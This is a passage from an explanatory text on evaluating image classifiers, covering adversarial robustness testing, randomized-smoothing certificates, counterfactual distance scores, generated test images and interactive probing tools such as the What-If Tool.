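Researchers have repeatedly taken a failed search for adversarial samples as evidence of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Each was supposed to protect an image classifier even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients: they made the gradient wrong, random or vanishingly small, so standard searches failed even though adversarial samples still existed. With searches adapted to each defence, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Under these attacks, five of the seven classified 5% or less of the images correctly at the distortion sizes for which their inventors had claimed robustness.

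They also point out an asymmetry. One successful attack refutes a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a search has failed because of a bad gradient:

- A single gradient step finds more flips than many steps.
- A search with black-box access finds more flips than one with full access.
- The search doesn't always succeed when it has an unlimited budget.
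- Random sampling finds flips where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't produce more flips.

Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs miss some cases, particularly in defences that inject random noise into the network. A tester who sees one of the signs should distrust her search, but the absence of signs doesn't show that the search was adequate.

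In 2020, Croce and Hein tried to make the test less dependent on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four searches with fixed settings: two improved versions of PGD with different losses, a method that looks for the smallest change, and Square Attack. It counts a classifier as beaten on an image if any of the four changes the classifier's decision. In 48 of 49 cases, the accuracy was lower than the original researchers had reported, in 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. The accuracy of one classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

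Their results show why a tester should use several kinds of search. One model classified 79.28% of images correctly before any attack. The search for the smallest change found no flips, so used alone it would have made the model look perfectly robust. Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, cut the accuracy to 20.44%. All four searches together cut it to 18.50%.

One family of defences, adversarial training, held up when tested. The developer searches for adversarial samples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims for a well-known model trained this way, and AutoAttack lowered its accuracy under attack only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

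### Robust image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation to date, and according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it remains the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results from PGD alone depend heavily on settings and implementation details. The choice between PGD and AutoAttack can still matter for recent models. An ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) got 48.4% of images right under a 100-step PGD search, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

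In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the figures for 186 models on RobustBench. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. When AutoAttack may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the model's accuracy falls to 75.28%. An attacker can therefore overturn about one in five of its correct decisions with almost invisible changes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the 30 robust models average 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack, even though the attack may change each pixel only half as much.

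Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The robust models in Bunzel's collection were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A clinic whose photos nobody has a reason to manipulate might reasonably prefer the ordinary network, even though almost any adversarial search will succeed against it.

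Researchers increasingly examine how well these searches work. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares attack implementations under one protocol and publishes a ranking, so that testers can choose those most likely to expose a model's true worst case. The paper notes that a certificate of robustness is worthless if the attack behind it was weak.

The evidence is thinner for large language models. *Position* (2025) argues that progress was slow even on small changes to images, partly because of careless evaluation, and that the corresponding problems for language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers broke more than 50 published defences by tailoring attacks to them. It predicts fewer such independent tests for language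 models because they cost too much to run. When an attack on a language model reportedly fails, it is therefore worth asking who ran it and how much effort they put in.

### Certificates from noisy copies

A certificate guarantees mathematically that no change within a stated size will alter the classifier's decision, which a failed search for adversarial samples cannot do. Exact methods determine whether any permitted change would alter the class, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues found none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Conservative methods can handle larger networks, but they sometimes fail to certify a stable decision.

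Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. It turns any classifier f into a new, smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs f on each copy, and returns the most frequent class. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than the L2 radius

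R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most frequent class, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, because about 84% of normally distributed values lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean. If the tester knows only p₁, she can assume that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

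The proof works because an adversary who moves the input by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. The new cloud overlaps the old one, so f can't give completely different answers on it. Cohen and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the share of copies that f assigns to the original class falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. As long as that share stays above one half, g's answer doesn't change.

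Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a sample. Suppose the technician makes 1,000 noisy copies of the clinician's photo with σ = 0.25, and f returns "benign" for all of them. If he wants 99.9% confidence, he can use the same reasoning as for a run without flips:

p₁ ≥ 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931

Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. If the classifier had labelled ten of the 1,000 copies "melanoma", the radius would have been about 0.49. To keep the statistics valid, Cohen and colleagues use a separate small batch of copies to choose the class before they estimate p₁.

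The radius grows slowly as copies are added. With 100,000 agreeing copies, it would rise from 0.62 to about 0.95. The same limit applies to the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs. With noise of 0.1 per input, its score lies five standard deviations from the boundary, so the formula gives a radius of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is exactly the boundary distance. But the technician would need about 24 million agreeing copies to demonstrate the probability this radius requires, and with 1,000 copies he could certify a radius of only about 0.25.

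The certificate holds for g, the majority vote, and not for f, the classifier that made the clinician's decision. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 moves each copy a distance of about 97 from the original. All 1,000 copies are therefore far from the photo, and f could still flip at a distance of 0.01. The run shows only one thing about f, which is that its flip rate under this noise is at most 0.7%, with the same 99.9% confidence.

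A user with black-box access could build the majority vote herself and rely on that instead. It would probably work badly with an ordinary classifier, because such strong noise makes a photo look unlike anything in the training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the resulting classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet photos correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified within a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 1.0, their best figure was 37%. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

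The certified radius of 0.62 also excludes some changes that no person would notice. Brightening every value of the 224-pixel photo by one level out of 255, for example, gives an L2 size of about 1.5. A clinician concerned about lighting would learn more by testing the classifier on photos taken under different lighting. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that normally distributed noise of equal strength in every direction can only certify a ball around the input. Researchers have since developed other kinds of noise for regions of other shapes.

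### Whether the search helps an ordinary user

For an ordinary image classifier without adversarial training, Cohen and colleagues write that an adversary can usually flip the decision with a change to the image too small for the human eye to see. They don't give an exact share. If nearly every decision fails this test, a failure is only weak evidence that a particular decision is wrong. Suppose 10% of a classifier's decisions are wrong, and the search finds such a change for 99% of the correct decisions and 99.9% of the wrong ones. If the search succeeds on her photo, the clinician should raise her estimate of an error only from 10% to 10.1%, because she could have predicted that result from the classifier alone, before she chose the photo.

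The size of the change that flips the decision may tell the clinician more if she compares it with the sizes for similar inputs. The technician could run the same search, with the same settings, on 200 earlier photos that the classifier labelled "benign". If the clinician's photo flips at an L2 distance of 0.4, and only 12 of the 200 flip at a shorter distance, the decision on her photo is among the 6% or so closest to the boundary. That would be a reason to look at the mole again, and a better one if the technician also had biopsy results and found that decisions with short distances were wrong more often.

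This comparison has two weaknesses. The search gives only an upper limit for each distance, so a photo may look safe because the search missed a closer adversarial sample. The distance may also add no information beyond the score. For the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, the boundary distance is always the score divided by 100, so ranking cases by distance is the same as ranking them by score. In a neural network the two rankings can differ, but the technician should check that they do before he runs thousands of queries on each photo.

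A worst-case search is more useful when the input has a few meaningful features. In the nurse's loan application, a small change gives a slightly different income or job title that an applicant could have. Testing nine incomes doesn't require an algorithm, but five fields with ten plausible values each make 100,000 combinations, and a search could find the most similar approved application without testing them all. The search also matters when the person supplying the input benefits from a particular answer, such as a claimant who sends an insurer photos of a damaged car. The insurer needs to know how often a manipulated photo would succeed, which is a model-level question.

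### CERTIFAI's distance as a robustness score

CERTIFAI provides such a measure and needs only black-box access. For each input, its genetic algorithm returns the closest counterfactual it has found, and the distance between the two is the robustness score for that decision. Sharma and colleagues average this distance over many inputs to get the CERScore, which they use to compare classifiers.

CERTIFAI's distance measure depends on the type of data. For tables, it adds up the changes to the numerical features and counts how many categorical features have changed. If the training data are available, it scales each numerical change by how much that feature normally varies. For images, it divides 1 by the structural similarity index, so identical images are at a distance of 1. Users can restrict each feature to a plausible range or keep it fixed. Without these restrictions, the nearest counterfactual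 for one person at risk of diabetes had a body mass index of 10.1, which no one could reach by losing weight.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the score distinguishes between classifiers. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network all reached 95.67% accuracy. Their average distances, divided by the typical distance between two flowers of the same class, were 0.132 for the decision tree, 0.235 for the support vector machine and 0.241 for the neural network. A developer could use this to reject the decision tree, because the flowers lay closer to its decision boundary.

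They also compared three large image classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photos. Inception-v3 had the highest CERScore at 1.17, followed by MobileNet at 1.08 and ResNet-50 at 1.06. An established gradient-based score ranked the three in the same order, although the confidence intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap. The distances look too large. A CERScore of 1.17 corresponds to a structural similarity of about 0.85, close to the 0.827 that Chuah and colleagues measured for visibly blurred chest X-rays. Gradient searches usually find changes too small to see that flip an ordinary network's decision, so the genetic algorithm probably stopped far from the nearest adversarial images.

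An applicant could use the distances to look for discrimination. Sharma and colleagues ran the search twice for people whom an income classifier had placed in the lower bracket, first with race or gender fixed and then with it free to change. For one person, allowing race to change produced a counterfactual of a different race and shortened the distance from 1.59 to 1.15. For another, it made no difference. The algorithm starts from random inputs, so the applicant should have both searches repeated before drawing a conclusion.

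*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) criticises CERTIFAI for minimising only distance, not the number of features changed. A counterfactual that changes seven fields slightly may be closer to the original input than one that changes a single field, but it is harder for an applicant to understand or act on.

Scher and Trügler raise the main objection to using the distance as a general robustness score. They show that a decision with a longer distance can be more likely to flip by chance than one with a shorter distance. They make a partial exception for linear classifiers, where the boundary is straight. For these, a shorter distance always means a higher flip rate if the errors are the same for every input and equally large in every direction. Few classifiers in use are that simple, and a tester who can describe the errors well enough to check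 these conditions can estimate the flip rate directly.

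## Generating new test inputs

The clinician may want to know whether the classifier would still label the mole benign if her patient had darker skin. She can't photograph the same mole on someone else, but a generative model can produce an image of it on darker skin. Noise and blur can't make this change because they alter pixels without regard to what the pixels show, and an adversarial search usually produces a faint pattern that means nothing to a person.

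A hospital may want to know whether its X-ray classifier's results depend on the scanner, and an insurer may want to know whether the background of a photo affects the assessment of a damaged car. Each needs a realistic picture that differs from the original only in that respect, but it is difficult to keep everything else the same.

### Editing a real photo

Suppose the technician wants to darken the skin around the mole without changing the mole. He first agrees with the clinician on the expected result. Melanoma is less common in people with dark skin, so a lower melanoma score might be defensible, but the score should not rise. He then works through five steps.

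1. He encodes the photo. Software looks for a latent code, a list of numbers from which the generator can redraw the photo.
2. He changes one attribute, either by altering the code or by describing the change in words.
3. The generator decodes the result into a new photo.
4. He submits three photos to the classifier: the original, the version redrawn without any edit, and the edited version.
5. A dermatologist who hasn't seen the scores inspects the edited photo. She checks that the skin is darker, that the mole looks the same and that the photo could pass for a real one.

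For a generator g and an original photo x, the first step is often a minimisation problem:

minimise d(x, g(w)) over all codes w

Here d measures the difference between the original and the redrawn photo. The smallest difference is rarely zero, because a generator can only draw the kinds of pictures it has learned. The technician needs the redrawn photo in step 4 to see how much this difference matters.

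### Latent codes, text instructions and wholly new images

StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, builds a picture in layers. The early layers determine coarse features such as pose, and the later ones finer features such as colour. Feeding the code of a second picture into some of the layers can give one face the skin colour of another. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, report that encoding a photo took up to two minutes, after which edits were almost instant. The method works best on standardised pictures, such as cropped faces or medical scans, and the generator needs at least several thousand of them for training.

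Text-guided editing usually relies on a diffusion model, which has learned to generate pictures by removing noise step by step. To edit a photo, the software adds noise to it, then removes the noise while following a text description. The original description should reproduce the original photo, and changing one word should produce the same scene with one thing changed. The user needs no reference pictures and can request almost any change she can describe. But a single new word can alter the whole picture unless the software preserves the rest.

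*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method by Luo and colleagues that combines the two approaches. The user lists attributes in words, and an algorithm then searches for the mixture of edits to a StyleGAN code that changes the classifier's decision.

A tester can also have the generator create entirely new images from a description. There is then no original decision to compare them with, so the result is a model-level evaluation. It can show that a classifier recognises few moles on dark skin, but not whether the classifier would have classified a particular patient's mole differently. Rendered 3D scenes serve the same purpose if a 3D model of the object exists.

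### A smile classifier and what its heat maps missed

Kirchler and colleagues trained a network to tell smiling faces from non-smiling ones. It was right on 93.6% of the validation photos. They then used five faces to compare four kinds of heat map with an interface where a user edits the face and watches the score.

The interface shows several versions of the face, sorted by a score from −1 (not smiling) to +1 (smiling). The user picks one, replaces or blends the code in a group of layers, and sees the new picture with its score. Kirchler and colleagues got the best results with reference faces that resembled the original in everything except the attribute they wanted to test. To test skin colour, for example, they chose faces of similar age, perceived gender and orientation.

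All the heat maps highlighted mainly the mouth, the area most people would expect a smile classifier to use. But editing two of the faces to close an open mouth hardly lowered the score. On the face that the network had classified with the least confidence, darker skin and hair produced a confident "not smiling", and moderate makeup produced a confident "smiling", although the expression barely changed. Kirchler and colleagues suspect that the makeup effect comes from the training photos, which show celebrities. Women at public events are more likely than other celebrities to wear makeup and to smile.

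A heat map can't reveal this kind of dependence, because it marks places in the picture but doesn't show which colour would have changed the score. The region around the mouth includes both skin and lipstick, so a map that highlights the mouth doesn't show which of them the classifier responds to.

The effects varied from face to face. Darker skin made no difference for two faces that the network classified as smiling with high confidence, and on one face makeup lowered the score instead of raising it. The edits didn't perfectly isolate skin tone. The version with darker skin also had slightly larger eyes, and small changes in skin tone were hard to tell from changes in lighting.

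These case studies on hand-picked faces show that skin colour and makeup can change this network's answer, but not how often they do. Kirchler and colleagues also didn't run a trial with users, so their results don't show that other people would find the same faults or judge the classifier's answers better afterwards. They acknowledge that confirmation bias may persist in an interactive tool. A user who expects a bias against dark skin may stop at the first edit that seems to confirm it.

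### Separating the edit from the reconstruction

Suppose the classifier gives the clinician's original photo a benign score of 0.91, the unedited reconstruction 0.78, and the version with darker skin 0.40. Reconstruction alone lowers the score by 0.13, and the edit lowers it by a further 0.38. Someone who compared only the original and the edited photo would wrongly attribute the full drop of 0.51 to darker skin.

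The reconstruction has a melanoma score of 0.22, which has already crossed the clinic's threshold of 0.209. The technician therefore can't claim that darker skin flipped the decision, even though most of the fall in the score followed the edit. He could make that claim if the threshold were 0.5.

Even the split into 0.13 and 0.38 is approximate. Most networks squeeze their raw output into a scale from 0 to 1, so moving the score by the same amount takes a larger change in the raw output near the ends of the scale. The log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), undo the squeezing. Scores of 0.91, 0.78 and 0.40 become 2.31, 1.27 and −0.41, and in log-odds the reconstruction accounts for 39% of the fall instead of 25%.

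The technician could look for a code that redraws the photo more faithfully. Kirchler and colleagues found that they could reconstruct faces more closely by using a separate code for every layer, but that this made the faces harder to edit.

Prabhu and colleagues used the same control for a whole test set with LANCE, a system that automates the editing. One model writes a caption for a photo, a language model changes a single element of the caption, and a diffusion model edits the photo to match. The language model may change the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture, for instance from a photo to a painting. In one example, LANCE replaced the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers, and the classifier no longer recognised the dog sled.

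LANCE was applied to photos from 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise by their surroundings. ResNet-50, the standard network from earlier examples, correctly classified 79.9% of both the original photos and their reconstructions, and 74.0% of the edited photos. For three other models, accuracy on the reconstructions was within half a point of the original figure, and the edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points. Reconstruction errors therefore can't explain the average drop. They could still explain a changed prediction on any one photo, so a check of a single decision also needs to test a reconstruction of that photo.

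Another possible explanation, that some edited photos no longer show the labelled object, is harder to exclude. Fifteen people examined 50 of the edited photos and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer showed the object, the classifier's measured accuracy could fall by about four points (5% of 80%) with no new mistakes, which would account for most of ResNet-50's 5.9-point drop. The sample is too small to settle the question, and a developer who wanted to rely on the drop would have to inspect many more photos.

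### Attributes that change together

Two attributes are entangled if the generator can't change one without changing the other. This happens when they usually occur together in the training pictures. When Kirchler and colleagues had an algorithm learn a "makeup" direction from labelled photos and move a face along it, the shape of the face and its expression changed too. A change in the smile score is then little evidence of how makeup affects the score.

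Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, a collection of air that makes the lung collapse, by inserting a drain. In one large dataset of chest X-rays, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier can do well by looking for the drain. To check whether it relies on the drain, a tester needs X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, but a generator trained on similar X-rays tends to remove the drain along with the pneumothorax.

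*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) solves this with two masks, which are areas outlined on the X-ray. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax, and the keep mask covers the drain. At every diffusion step, the text instruction acts only inside the edit mask, and the software restores anything that changed inside the keep mask. The rest of the image can change slightly so that no visible seam appears around the edit.

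Pérez-García and colleagues trained their generator on 487,680 X-rays and used it to test two pairs of classifiers. In each pair, one classifier had learned from data with a misleading shortcut and the other from more suitable data. The shortcut was the chest drain for pneumothorax and the source of the image for COVID-19, where all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. The classifier could tell the collections apart, for example, by the letters that mark left and right. The researchers removed the signs of COVID-19 from positive X-rays but left such markers in place.

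| Task | Training data | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | With the shortcut | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | More suitable | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | With the shortcut | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | More suitable | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The COVID-19 classifier with 99.1% accuracy appeared far better than the more robust classifier on the real X-rays, but it still reported the disease in about 19 out of 20 X-rays from which the editor had removed it.

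The sturdier classifiers also help check the edits, because they should have failed too if the editor had left obvious traces of disease behind. The check works well for COVID-19. For pneumothorax, the sturdier classifier's accuracy falls by 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this to a milder dependence on the drain, but traces of pneumothorax that the editor missed could also explain it. The check also can't rule out a flaw in the edits that misleads only the weaker classifier.

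Masks help only where the entangled features occupy different parts of the picture. The technician could put the mole in the keep mask and the surrounding skin in the edit mask, but the mole's border lies where the two masks meet. If the generator blends that border into the darker skin, it may smooth away the ragged edge that should raise the melanoma score.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit uses the same software to make a change of roughly the same size to something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the cloth at the edge of the photo. Suppose the technician makes 19 such edits and gets benign scores between 0.72 and 0.81. The version with darker skin scored 0.40, below all of them. If darkening the skin had no more effect than a placebo, it would have a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of producing the lowest of the 20 scores.

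Placebo edits reveal side effects that every edit shares, such as a slight smoothing of the skin or a faint pattern left by the decoder, but not those specific to one edit. If the generator makes the border of the mole more ragged whenever it darkens the skin, all 19 placebos will look harmless and the technician will wrongly attribute the effect to skin colour. To check for this, the technician can subtract the unedited reconstruction from the edited photo, pixel by pixel, and see whether anything inside the mole has changed.

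Placebos don't show whether an edit worked. In the LANCE study, people rated how well each photo matched the requested change on a scale from 1 to 5, and background edits scored only 3.3, partly because the software sometimes altered the wrong region. When an edit fails, a classifier may pass the test only because the two photos are nearly the same.

### New images from a description

When the generator starts from a description, it fills in everything the description leaves open. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) show in *Dataset Interfaces* that this can badly mislead a tester. To test whether an ImageNet classifier would recognise a plate lying in grass, they asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photos of "a plate in the grass". The classifier got only 2% of them right.

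The main problem was empty plates rather than grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but almost all the generated ones were empty. To generate plates more like ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues then used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the generator's vocabulary from the training photos of a class without changing the generator itself. With this word in place of "plate", accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. When they asked for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, to confirm that emptiness was the cause.

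A developer who believed the first result might have collected thousands of photos of plates on lawns, and the classifier would still have failed on empty plates. The same could happen with a request for "a mole on dark skin". If the generator draws a textbook mole, sharply lit and centred, the classifier may respond to any of those features.

Textual inversion needs example photos of each class to learn its words, and an outside auditor may not have the classifier's training data. She can still recreate a few of the generated scenes with real objects and photograph them, following the example of the plate photographs. If the classifier fails on the generated pictures but not on the real ones, the generator is the more likely cause.

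### Images that are invalid or have changed class

A generated picture can fail as a test input because nobody can tell what it shows, or because it clearly shows something other than what was intended. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured both problems. They call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the classifier's classes, even if it doesn't look realistic.

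Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three classifiers, for handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. Each generator started from examples of a single class, the digit 5 or a pizza, and searched for pictures that the classifier no longer assigned to that class. They then had each picture judged by two of 220 crowd workers and left out the pictures on which the two workers disagreed about validity.

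People judged 90% of the house-number pictures from Sinvad, a latent-code generator, to be valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. In the other 91%, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their class. On handwritten digits, the two generators that edit latent codes kept the class in 54% and 58% of cases, while those that alter pixels or redraw the pen strokes kept it in at least 92%.

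The generators' search method probably contributes to this. A search for any picture the classifier no longer calls a 5 can succeed by fooling the classifier or by turning the 5 into a 6. The risk is lower if the technician chooses an edit in advance and accepts whatever the classifier decides, but he still has to check whether the edit changed the picture's true class.

People still need to review generated inputs, even with automated checks. Riccio and Tonella tried two programs that learn to compress and redraw the training pictures and reject any new picture they can't redraw well. Their decisions matched people's 78% of the time. The programs rejected many readable digits because the background was not completely black, and they accepted every generated picture of an everyday object, including some that people found meaningless. Neither program checks whether the picture still belongs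 to its original class.

The technician can have dermatologists review the generated photos blind, as with the blurred ones. Suppose he generates 100 versions with different skin tones and backgrounds, and the decision flips on 20 of them. The dermatologists reject 15 of the 100 because the mole is unrecognisable or looks like a different lesion. Of those 15, 12 were flips, which leaves 8 flips in 85 valid images, a flip rate of 9.4% instead of 20%.

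In this example, the decision flipped on 80% of the rejected images. Such a high share suggests that the first result came more from the generator's failures than from the attributes he chose. Like any flip rate, the 9.4% holds only for the mixture sampled, here the skin tones and backgrounds he requested.

### Showing the same images to people and to the classifier

Some generated inputs have no correct class. A face halfway between two invented faces belongs to nobody, so there is no record of whether it shows the same person as either of them. A tester can still check whether the classifier judges it as people would. Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exploring the Lands Between* with face recognition, which many phones use for unlocking.

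One study used StyleGAN2 to create 40 faces and 28 variants of each. Ten people judged whether each variant showed the same person as the original, which gave 11,200 answers from 100 participants. The study also ran the face-recognition model Dlib on the same pairs. Some variants were small random changes, and others lay on the path between two faces. To make the rest, an algorithm started from a different face and adjusted that face's latent code until Dlib rated the result very close to the original.

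| Second picture | People who saw the same person | Pairs that Dlib accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 98% | 100% |
| Small random change | 84% | 99% |
| A quarter of the way to another face | 59% | 88% |
| Halfway to another face | 13% | 35% |
| Another face | 2% | 2% |
| Another face, closely adjusted to match | 31% | 99% |

Dlib accepted nearly all of the adjusted faces, while people accepted them in fewer than a third of their answers. These faces resemble adversarial samples, except that the changes are plainly visible. On clear cases, people and the model gave nearly the same answers, so a test limited to real photos of different people might have found no problem.

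A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. Dlib measures the distance between two faces, which averaged 0.31 for the adjusted faces and 0.42 for the faces a quarter of the way to another person. Lowering the threshold from its default of 0.6 would therefore tend to reject the quarter-way faces, which most people accepted, before the adjusted ones.

The adjusted faces fooled other models less often. Two of the three other models accepted about 70% of them. The third accepted 22%, but it also rejected faces with small random changes much more often. Mecke and colleagues inspected the pairs with the largest disagreements and found that Dlib often confused children whom people could tell apart. It also tended to reject pairs that differed in age, pose or accessories such as glasses, which people were more likely to judge as the same person.

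They suggest showing a phone's owner the faces that could unlock it. She could then judge whether the phone unlocks too easily, without a panel of raters. Comparison with human judgement suits tasks that people do well, like recognising a face or a voice. It wouldn't work for diagnosing moles, because the majority opinion of untrained people isn't a valid standard for a diagnosis, and even dermatologists would need a biopsy in many cases.

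### Bias in the generator and cases it can't draw

A generator's stereotypes affect its edits. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the diffusion model also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" also changed the people's apparent race. A tester who used such edits to check whether a classifier depends on occupation would unknowingly be testing gender or race.

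Bias can also enter through the reconstruction. Kirchler and colleagues expect a generator trained on unbalanced data to reconstruct and edit images of underrepresented groups less well. Suppose reconstruction alone lowers the benign score by 0.02 for patients with light skin and by 0.13 for patients with dark skin. A tester who ignored this effect would attribute the difference to the classifier, although the generator caused it. Testers therefore have to measure the effect separately for each group.

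A classifier's success on generated inputs can also be misleading. Mecke and colleagues warn that a generator may hide a classifier's weakness if the two have similar biases. For example, some melanomas have little or no pigment and look pink. If these are rare in the generator's training data, a request for a thousand varied images of melanomas may produce only brown and black ones. A classifier trained on similar data could recognise them all and still miss pink melanomas.

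More images from the same generator wouldn't expose that gap, and neither would placebo edits or a reconstruction control, since all of them are limited to what the generator can draw. Newer generators produce more convincing images than those in these studies, but a convincing image of a common melanoma doesn't help test a classifier on a rare one. Even a few real examples are useful. Pérez-García and colleagues had only 16 real test X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with more than 600 edited ones. Sixteen are too few for a precise error rate, but if a classifier failed on most of them, the hospital would know that editing hadn't caused those failures.

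## Exploring a classifier with interactive tools

The face editor that Kirchler and colleagues built is one of many programs that let a person alter an input and see the classifier's new decision. From the result, the user guesses what the classifier responds to, then makes another change to test the guess. Each round takes seconds, so people try changes that nobody would have put in a written plan, but they can also quickly convince themselves of something false.

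### One guess and how it failed

Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, go through the loop with a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. One person has capital gains of $3,411 and a score of 0.336, so the network predicts an income below $50,000. When they raise the gains to $20,000, the score rises to 0.991. From this change alone, one might guess that higher gains always raise the score.

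They then have the tool find the most similar person whom the network places in the high bracket. This person is slightly younger, works longer hours and has no capital gains. That doesn't fit the guess, although age or hours could explain the different result. To separate these explanations, Wexler and colleagues plot the first person's score over a range of gains, leaving everything else unchanged. A small gain lowers the score and a large one raises it, while a gain of zero doesn't count against anyone. About 90% of the people in the data have a gain of zero.

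Such a curve is called a partial dependence plot. It can describe one person, as here, or an average over all N people in a dataset:

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ s(xᵢ with the chosen feature set to v)

Here s is the score and xᵢ is the i-th person's record. The average is less useful for checking individual decisions. For example, if a change raises the score by 0.2 for half the people and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the average curve is flat even though everyone's score has moved.

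By default, the What-If Tool computes the curve at ten equally spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If gains range from $0 to about $100,000, the first two points are $0 and roughly $11,000, so the dip at small gains might not appear. The user would then have to narrow the range to see it.

### From tables to images

Prospector, an earlier tool from 2016, worked on tables such as health records. According to *Interacting with predictions* (2016), its developers wanted to give data scientists more than a single rough number for each feature's importance. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes a bar for each feature, coloured by the risk the model would predict at each value. The user drags a marker along the bar and watches the patient's predicted risk change.

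In one model, the predicted risk rose with blood glucose except for a sharp dip at the average value. The dip appeared because someone had replaced every missing reading with the average. Most patients had the average value, so it usually meant that nobody had measured their glucose. A patient whose measured glucose really was average would have received the risk estimate for untested people.

The What-If Tool followed in 2019. It needs only black-box access and lets users edit a record, rerun the model and compare two models. A researcher at a large technology company used it on a deployed model and found that varying one feature did not change the output for any record tested. The researcher had expected the feature to matter a great deal, so they checked the code and found a bug that kept it from reaching the model.

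Students at MIT used the tool on a classifier they had trained to imitate the Boston police's decisions about whom to search or frisk. For many encounters, the most similar encounter with the opposite decision differed only in the date, time and officer's ID. The students concluded that the officer mattered most, but the tool's measure of similarity favours such pairs. For a categorical feature, the distance between two different values is the probability that two random records share a value. If 100 officers had each made equally many stops, a different officer would add only 0.01 to the distance, while a different sex would add 0.5 in a dataset split evenly between men and women. The pairs show that changing the officer can flip the decision, but they are weaker evidence that the officer matters more than anything else.

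Wexler and colleagues had hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the tool. But it requires a trained model and a dataset, which an applicant like the nurse does not have, so most users turned out to have experience with machine learning.

Google's *What-If Tool*, which is used to probe trained models, is still available, but there is little sign of recent work on it. *Tools & Platforms*, the catalogue of the Google PAIR research group that made it, still offered the tool in November 2025. As of May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dated the last change to the code to September 2024. In June 2026, the newest conversation in the tool's forum was from October 2023.

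The same group's Learning Interpretability Tool is somewhat more current. Version 1.3, from October 2024, lets users examine how prompts affect language models such as Gemini and Llama (SourceForge, 2024). In March 2026, Google PAIR still offered the tool for installation, with separate examples for classifiers and generative models.

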